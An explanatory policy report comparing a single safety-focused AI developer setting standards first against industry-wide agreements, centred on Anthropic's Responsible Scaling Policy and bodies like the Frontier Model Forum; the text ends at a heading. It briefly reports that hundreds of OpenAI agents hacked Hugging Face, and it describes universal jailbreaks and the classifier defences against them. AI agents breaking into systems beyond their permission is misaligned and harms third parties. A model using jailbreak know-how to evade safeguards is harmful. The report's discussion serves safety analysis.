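# Who should set AI safety standards: one safety-focused developer going first, or the industry by agreement

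## What a safety standard is and who can set one

AI safety standards are stated practices and levels of protection meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies write some of these standards alone and agree on others together, and formal standards bodies and legislatures write the rest. People who build and study these systems disagree about where the process should start. Some want a safety-minded company to adopt strict practices first and get its rivals to follow. Others want the industry to agree on common practices, and a third group doubts that either approach will work without law.

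In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how much protection to put around its new model, Claude Opus 4. Its own policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that might have this ability if Anthropic could not confidently rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better in tests than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some tasks that stand in for weapons work. This did not prove that Opus 4 had the ability described in the policy, but Anthropic could no longer confidently rule it out. It added the safeguards at once, continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model proved less capable than feared.

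The safeguards had drawbacks. According to Anthropic's description at the time, they included AI filters that read users' messages and the model's answers and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. The filters used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also ran more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. One control required two people to approve access. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's secure computers. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make copying them slow and give security staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

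Anthropic's policy did not require its rivals to take on any of these burdens. Both a biologist whose question was wrongly blocked and a would-be attacker could turn to another company's model.

### Terms, companies and bodies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A safety standard is a stated practice or level of protection that people can use to judge a developer's conduct. Officials and engineers often mean something narrower. In an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing for technical standards in AI safety, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung use the US government's definition: "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products and processes. A rule that only one company follows would hardly count under that definition. The broader sense, which includes such a rule, is more useful here because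 much of the dispute is over whether one company's rule can become common.

Standards also differ in what they specify. Some specify a control, such as two-person approval, and others specify a result, such as security good enough to hold off sophisticated criminals. For future models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mostly specifies what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic made this change because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. The new approach leaves room for techniques that nobody has invented yet, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

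A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. A framework relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. One example is the weapons threshold that Opus 4 approached.

The main companies and bodies in the dispute are these:

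- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google develops the Gemini models through its laboratory, Google DeepMind.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own large models.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, does the same.
- Nvidia designs the chips on which much of the industry trains its models.
- The Frontier Model Forum is a safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.
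- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the government.
- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards for industries worldwide, including some on AI.
- The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private bodies that write standards in the United States.
- FINRA writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms.

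### Four places a standard can come from

A company can set a safety standard fastest by writing its own policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approves them after consulting a trust that is part of the company's governance. No rival or regulator has to agree, whether a change tightens the standard or loosens it. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

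Companies can instead agree on a standard together. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) names six that signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the results. An external audit here means a check of a developer's safety claims by people who do not work for it. President Trump also signed, but the steps remain voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

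An agreement can also be backed by a permanent body, such as a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which an industry runs to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government regulator. FINRA is the usual American example, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on it. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they intend to start without government oversight.

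Formal standards bodies also work by consensus, but under procedural rules that a private pact lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues list these rules as open participation, a balance of interests among participants, and a right of appeal. In June 2026, ANSI invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for the risks specific to frontier AI (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*). INCITS, an accredited committee for information technology, runs the project, and the director of the Frontier Model Forum has publicly backed it.

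This source has a legal advantage. Competitors who meet to agree on their behavior risk breaking antitrust law, but US law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting. O'Keefe and colleagues list considerable drawbacks: the process is slow, industry employees fill many of the seats, and a finished standard often costs hundreds of dollars to read.

Law is the only one of the four that binds a company against its will. Three US states have passed statutes on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and the European Union has its AI Act. Legislators can leave the technical detail to an agency or require companies to follow a standard that a private body has already written. The EU often passes a general requirement first and leaves European standards bodies to fill in the detail.

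### One practice in all four places

The practice of publishing a safety framework has now appeared in all of these places. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged at an international summit in Seoul to publish their own. Lawmakers followed with SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and a code of practice under the AI Act in the EU. The INCITS project would add a formal standard.

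According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a standard in the United States typically begins with experts in an industry converging on good practice. A private standards body then writes it down, the law adopts the result, and an international body such as ISO tries to harmonise it across countries. For safety frameworks, legislators acted before a standards body had written down the practice.

Anthropic sees the sequence as evidence that its example worked. The dates fit that explanation, but they would also fit if every developer was responding to the same public worry, and Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation. The new laws, as Anthropic describes them, require developers to write and publish a plan for catastrophic risk. This is much less demanding than requiring them to install the weapons filters that protected Opus 4. Anthropic reports only that some other companies have added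 similar filters. ARI wants Congress to close the gap between publishing a plan and having adequate safeguards by holding every published framework to federal minimum standards.

### The leader route and the consensus route

On the leader route, one developer or a few adopt strict practices first and expect others, or lawmakers, to follow. Its supporters hope for a race to the top, in which one firm's better safety practice gives its rivals reason to match it. Customers might start to ask for the safer product, or employees might prefer to work for the firm that makes it. Rivals also can't use the excuse that a practice is impossible once another firm has made it work.

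In the consensus approach, developers agree on common standards through a shared body, a pledge or a formal standards process. No developer has to act alone, but the standard can contain only what the members will accept.

Anthropic is taking both routes at once. It publishes its own Responsible Scaling Policy while helping to plan the Standards Authority, and some of the policy's promises depend on what its competitors do. These promises concern models powerful enough to automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. It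 does not promise to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, although it says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the policy does not cover.

The heads of the three leading American developers agree with one another more than this report's two options suggest. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, but they disagreed about how much power the federal government should hold.

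### Free-riding and the collective action problem

Both routes face a collective action problem, in which a group does less than all its members would prefer because they are tempted to free-ride or fear that rivals will. Free-riding means gaining from others' safety efforts without bearing the cost. For example, every developer might be better off if all of them protected their models against misuse by weapon-makers, but each would still save money if the others paid for protection and it did not.

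Companies have selfish reasons to be careful, because an unsafe product loses customers and invites lawsuits. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that a company certain to be first with a new kind of system would spend on safety as far as regulators, liability law and the market rewarded it for doing so. In a race, the same company may spend less, because putting time and money into safety could make it lose the lead. The same logic applies to states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes free-riding countries that benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep developing their own.

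The problem is more serious when a safety measure costs more. Anthropic reports that it put the Opus 4 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that it could do the same for more capable models, whose safeguards would also have to keep out the best-equipped states.

Protection against weapon-making has the further problem that an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If four out of five developers install good filters, those four carry the full burden of doing so, but the public may gain little. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning to argue that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for any company that wants to continue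 development.

### Where the two routes differ

A developer that goes first pays for the safety standard alone, and it may never recover the money if customers do not care and rivals do not follow. Under an agreement, the members share the cost, but a company that stays outside pays nothing and may pick up the customers whom the members turn away.

Someone also has to check that developers keep their promises. Under the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, and outside review is required only in certain cases. A shared body could appoint auditors for all developers, but the obvious source of its money and technical knowledge would be the companies under audit.

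One company can adopt a strict safety rule as soon as its leaders agree, whereas an industry group has to wait for its slower members and may have to weaken the rule to keep them. But a mild rule that every developer follows could prevent more harm than a strict one that only one follows.

Whoever sets the standard may also gain power through capture, which means bending rules, or a rule-making body, to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. If the leading developer's private policy becomes the model for a statute, that developer has in effect written the law for its competitors. The founders of a shared body could do much the same by agreeing on requirements that cost them little but that a small newcomer cannot afford.

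## The case for a safety-focused developer going first

Anthropic has made the most detailed argument for going first, and it designed its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), around that argument. When Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, language models did little more than chat. Nobody knew when one might become good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic wanted a policy for dangers that did not exist yet but could arrive quickly.

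### How the original policy worked

Under the policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter protections to a model if it reached a capability threshold. The company called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 protections had to withstand sophisticated attackers, mainly those without state backing. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it did not know what safeguards a model several generations away would need.

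Anthropic's safety commitments mattered most when its safeguards were not ready. The company committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, describes the same rule for releases, under which the company tests a model for dangerous abilities and, if the model is too risky, holds it back until the safeguards are good enough.

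Many readers took this as a promise to stop alone if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, says the company is to blame for that impression. Anthropic could always amend the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had suggested a similar exception when it first proposed the policies. Under METR's proposal, a cautious developer might carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government openly that its own work was no longer safe.

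### What Anthropic hoped to achieve

Anthropic expected the policy to change its own behavior first. If the next model can't launch without a safeguard, the people who want to launch it have a reason to help build the safeguard. A safety team that can only recommend safeguards has to compete for engineers with every other team in the company.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy in a race to the top, and that similar policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would add its own protections and share its test results with other companies and governments, to warn them and persuade them to act as well. No company could build some safeguards alone, such as protection against the best-equipped states. Anthropic hoped that by the time models needed those safeguards, the danger would be clear enough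 for governments to help.

The plan was for one company to act alone first, then use evidence from the thresholds to persuade governments to act together. A company can spend its own money on a suspicion, but it needs much better evidence to persuade a competitor or a legislature to do the same.

Karnofsky describes the original aims a little differently. He wanted the policies to make developers work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about which AI abilities are dangerous and what to do about them. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal. He did not think these aims required unbreakable promises, because he expected that a company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary for safe development would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of going without it.

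His second aim may provide the best practical argument for going first. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and they find it much easier to require something that developers already do. Suppose a legislator wants every frontier developer to filter out help with biological weapons. If nobody has built such a filter, companies can say that it would not work or would ruin their products. If one company already runs it on its best model, the argument moves on to how much it costs and who should pay.

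Karnofsky hoped that a worried public would lead governments to treat these voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them. Without that public worry, the practices might be the best protection available. In February 2026 he judged that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

### Building the May 2025 protections

The protections for Claude Opus 4 are the best available test of the argument, because they were costly and Anthropic described them at length. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing them before it knew whether they would be needed. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell well short of the weapons threshold but had improved at some related tasks. Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model regardless of the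 test results, partly to practise running them. Some outside testers then reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

To decide what the protections should stop, Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, who said that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. A model would therefore help most by answering many questions over a long period. Single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, mattered much less.

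This led Anthropic to focus on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its limits, and a universal one works reliably across many questions. If an attacker has to find a new trick for every question, or can only use a trick that makes the model much less capable, the model may not help them much.

The main defence was the filters on messages and answers, which are language models that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were close to dangerous ones. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the filters to block the harmful ones and let the permitted ones through. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also referred to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

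Because Anthropic did not expect the filters to catch everything, it also ran more powerful classifiers on finished conversations. These had more time and computing power to find a jailbreak, but they could not interrupt it. The company paid outside researchers for reporting universal jailbreaks and hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. When a new one turned up, Anthropic had a language model write many variations on it and used them to train a classifier to recognise similar attacks. It aimed to close each gap within days or weeks.

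The filters also needed exemptions, because vaccine researchers may need some of the same information as weapon-makers. Organisations could apply for an exemption, which Anthropic granted after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. It continued to monitor their use and could turn the filters back on.

Employees who needed access to the weights now had to have a physical security key and give a reason, as well as get a second person's approval, and their permission expired automatically. Work computers would run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews. Anthropic had expected in its policy that 5 to 10 percent of staff would have to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent. It did not try to defend against state hackers who targeted it specifically, or against employees with regular access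 to the systems that handled the weights.

### What changed inside the company

These measures needed cooperation from people who did not work on safety. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve Claude to customers, and keep the filters fast and cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky says many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

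He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a policy much like the RSP. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created a need for them. The policy also made the goal official, so a team whose plans would weaken the filters had to deal with the officer responsible for the RSP. When someone proposed a change, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next public report on its safeguards.

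Karnofsky helped invent these policies and has a stake in their reputation, but he says he is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort that went into them. He also worries that the attention to model weights drew people away from duller improvements that would have made the whole company more secure. These doubts make his account more believable. They also suggest that a public promise can tie up a company's best safety staff on the danger it happened to name in advance.

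### What the protections proved

In tests before the launch, the filters substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks. They also blocked far fewer harmless requests than Anthropic's early research versions had. Anthropic and its outside testers still found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, which the company says it fixed. Anthropic was testing its own product, though the researchers hunting for jailbreaks had a financial incentive to find them.

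Anthropic's conclusion that the ASL-3 protections were feasible seems right. The company sold one of the most capable models in the world with strict filters and stayed competitive.

It is much less clear that the danger was real. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

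Anthropic acted despite this uncertainty because its policy required caution when in doubt, but the uncertainty undermined the plan to use the thresholds as alarms. "We cannot rule it out" was reason enough for Anthropic to filter its own model, but a weak reason to ask every other developer to do the same. Anthropic admits that the thresholds created less agreement about risk than it had hoped, and that governments moved slowly even as the models improved.

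The filters have not clearly helped Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on X in October 2026. He wrote that its biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If he is right, most of the benefit goes to the public while customers bear most of the inconvenience, so customer demand is a poor basis for a race to the top.

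Supporters can reply that Amodei counts on regulators and on people who care where they work, as well as on customers. Joe Carlsmith is one example of a safety-minded recruit. He had led a team studying the risks of powerful AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

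The example is also weak evidence about safeguards that would be far more expensive. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that called the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Karnofsky says the old policy put the company under enormous pressure as its models approached the upper thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it might have to be the only developer to stop work, so it had a strong reason to find that the model had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself. Anthropic gave up the implied promise to pause alone when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

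### Why the leader should stay at the frontier

Supporters of having one developer go first think that a company with weaker models and less commercial pressure than the leaders would accomplish little by setting an example. Attackers can do little harm with a weak model, so a filter on it would prove nothing about filters on more dangerous models. Rivals could also say that customers accepted the filter only because they weren't paying for the best model.

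In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei makes the same argument in commercial terms. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety. If it were careful and failed, other executives would learn the opposite lesson.

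A company that is ahead can also delay a release until it has better safeguards. In a post on X responding to criticism of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was to delay the general release of Anthropic's first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by waiting.

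A company level with its rivals would have found that delay much harder to bear, so the case supports the idea that a lead can improve safety. But the lead ran out quickly. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay gave defenders a few months to prepare before others had a similar ability.

Karnofsky argues that a company has more credibility in proposing that everyone stop if it is leading the race. If it is losing, the others will suspect that it simply wants to avoid defeat. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone today, most people would think it deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

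Others see the leader's position differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was about to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead is not calling for a slowdown because it is losing. But a general slowdown could also help it stay ahead, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its executives care more about safety or about keeping their lead.

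### A small group of trusted developers

Some people would rather see a few careful developers lead together. If the strongest companies are well ahead of everyone else and trust one another, they can slow down at the same time without falling behind one another. They need only a large enough lead over the next company to use the time well, rather than the agreement of the whole industry, which the consensus route requires.

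Amodei moved towards this position in September 2026. He had long argued for investment in safety, but now wrote that developers must also improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX reacted favorably, according to Karpf.

A few American companies that slow down together can do so only for as long as their lead over China allows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. On this view, the companies could gain some useful time but would then need an international agreement. Amodei's essays put less weight on such an agreement. Lifland takes him to believe that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, although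 Amodei does not say so explicitly.

Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that antitrust law is an obstacle here too. The group's members would also have to trust one another. That would be hard, because people at Anthropic believe that no other company will act responsibly, according to Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026.

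### The objection that leading feeds the race

The main objection to the leader route centers on the same belief. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation statement, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first". They think they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will do it carefully.

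Suppose three companies each believe they are the most careful of the three. Each then has a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one. At most one of them can be right, but the belief speeds up all three. A safety-minded company that joins such a race also gives the others one more competitor, and each improvement in its models puts pressure on them to respond.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with his description. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company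 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting systems far more capable than people to act as people intend, and was not clearly on track to find one. This weakens the case for having the most careful company arrive first, because good intentions will not help much if nobody knows how to align such systems.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing on. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen a limited part of its record. He left two months before he would have received any shares in the company, although he still owned some in OpenAI.

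Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, also blamed competition for low spending on safety, including at Anthropic. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, which Benton attributed partly to luck. If he is right, Anthropic's cleaner record is not proof that its approach works.

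The companies' behavior after these incidents fits both sides of the argument. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training while they investigated, but both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. OpenAI said that it had begun training one on August 28. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products could be catastrophic, offer no convincing technical solution, and plead that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later he asked safety-minded staff to leave those companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He rejects each company's claim that it has to be first because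 only it will use the technology morally. He sees no company or country prepared to build such systems safely. He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio's own history gives the appeal some of its force. He says he dismissed warnings for years because he wanted to continue the research he loved, and he asks people at the companies whether they are doing the same. He acknowledges that they have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also has an interest in their answer, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it lacks time and people like them.

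Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing to hold it back. Since many companies and countries can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal how each of them does it. On this view, if Anthropic had never existed, others would still have built the technology, perhaps without the biological filters. He has also written that staying out of AI development could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian states.

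The reply holds if the other developers would have moved at nearly the same speed without Anthropic, because then its presence added safeguards and did little harm. If its models pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster, the benefit of its filters must be weighed against the time everyone lost for safety research. Nobody can measure the difference directly, since we can't observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic. The answer may also have changed over the years, because a company at the front of the field puts more pressure on its rivals than a small newcomer does.

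Amodei has conceded part of the objection. He writes in his September essay that preventing risks is no longer enough by itself and that capabilities must advance more slowly, which is close to saying that a race to the top can go too fast. He still rejects a halt. In the passage Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Lifland would pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

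Bengio's advice would also affect the strategy of having one safety-focused developer go first. Karnofsky says that policies like the RSP work mostly because employees take them seriously, since the text alone cannot force a company to do good work. If those employees left and the companies kept going, fewer people inside would insist on building the next set of filters well. Bengio is betting that those employees would do more good elsewhere.

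## The case for standards agreed across the industry

One developer going first works only if other companies choose to follow. Supporters of an industry agreement would rather have those companies commit at the start.

Supporters of industry-wide standards argue partly that a modest rule for every company can reduce risk more than perfect safety at one. Suppose six companies each have an independent 1 percent chance, in a given year, of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9 percent. If one company makes its own models perfectly safe, the figure falls to 4.9 percent. If all six halve their own risk, it falls to about 3 percent. These numbers are made up for illustration. The result changes if a single reckless company causes most of the danger, because the rule then does little unless that company obeys it.

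A common rule also removes the penalty for caution. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that this penalty grows over time, because a company that loses customers by launching late may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power to train its next model. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, gives two examples of companies yielding to this pressure. OpenAI spent less time on tests before release, and Anthropic dropped its strictest promise, saying that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pressure is real, but Anthropic also had doubts about its own thresholds, so Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left it no choice.

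If every developer has to spend 30 days testing a new model, each launch comes a month later, but customers can't get a model sooner by switching to a developer that skips the tests. A company that wanted to run the tests anyway therefore loses nothing to its rivals. The race continues, because companies can train their next model while they test the last one.

Developers also know more together than any of them knows alone. Each company sees only the attacks on its own models and the failures in its own tests. If one learns that a certain way of disguising a question gets past its filters, the others would want to know before an attacker tries it on them.

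A group could also build better tests, which the field badly needs. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by two former government AI officials and a colleague, warns that the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled. Benchmarks stop being useful once every model scores near the top, and results often come without any statement of their uncertainty. A company that writes its own tests may train its model to pass them, even without meaning to. For this reason Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants a shared body to develop tests and keep them secret from developers.

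Another argument concerns who has the right to decide. When Anthropic writes a rule, it decides for itself which dangers matter and how much inconvenience a biologist should put up with. Other researchers, customers and competitors have no say. In a shared process they can object before the rule takes effect, and they may accept a result they dislike if they had a fair hearing.

The argument for agreed standards supports a broad group better than a narrow one. In September 2026 the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allied governments will hesitate to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and that the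 public will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

All of these benefits depend on companies joining the agreement and keeping it. It therefore helps to ask what the group behind any scheme can do to a member that breaks the rules or a company that never joins.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, the loosest recent agreement, can do nothing in either case. In September 2026 King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran further confidential talks and published the principles on 4 December. The contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

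Under the Dumfries House Principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress and should serve people and the environment (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The principles also include prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. According to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), the ten principles are voluntary and have no list of signatories or means of enforcement.

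A company can hardly break a promise to be prudent if nobody has said what prudence requires. There is also no membership, so a company can't lose its good standing. The vagueness probably helped to bring such different people together, since Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Anthropic would have struggled to agree on a list of compulsory tests. Huang attended the September meeting, and in the same month he told a conference that predictions of an AI disaster were irresponsible.

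The principles may still be useful as a starting point. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said engineers now had to put them into practice. For him that means making clear who is accountable for a system at each stage, from design to retirement, and being ready to step in when something goes wrong. A safety standard would have to contain these details.

### The Frontier Model Forum

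The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership and more specific work. Its four founders started it in 2023 and set up an AI safety fund of more than $10 million, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026). Thomas writes that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum by April 2026. It develops good practices for the industry, supports AI safety research and helps its members warn one another about dangers.

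In March 2025 the members signed an agreement about these warnings. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampering with the data a model learns from
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, including who they are and how they operate
- worrying capabilities, such as signs that a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own

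If one developer discovers a universal jailbreak, it can share the method confidentially with the other members, who can test their own models and filters against it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them protect their models. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" questions in biology and cybersecurity, such as those a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker might both ask. The guidance comes with test datasets. The Forum's legal arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets and keep members within antitrust law.

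The Forum is reporting on its own success, and it gives no count of the warnings or example of a flaw that one company fixed because another warned it. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most important discoveries or only the ones they lose little by revealing.

A company usually loses little by sharing a jailbreak, and it can expect useful warnings in return. But if a discovery would embarrass the company or reveal its plans, a member might keep it to itself while still reading what the others send. The Forum has no legal power to punish that member, and the agreement does not require any member to hold back a dangerous model.

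A company outside the Forum doesn't receive the warnings, which gives it some reason to join. However, the Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This makes sense for safety, since withholding a warning about a dangerous jailbreak could leave an outsider's models vulnerable, but the Forum gives up some of its limited power over outsiders by sharing.

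### How FINRA governs brokers

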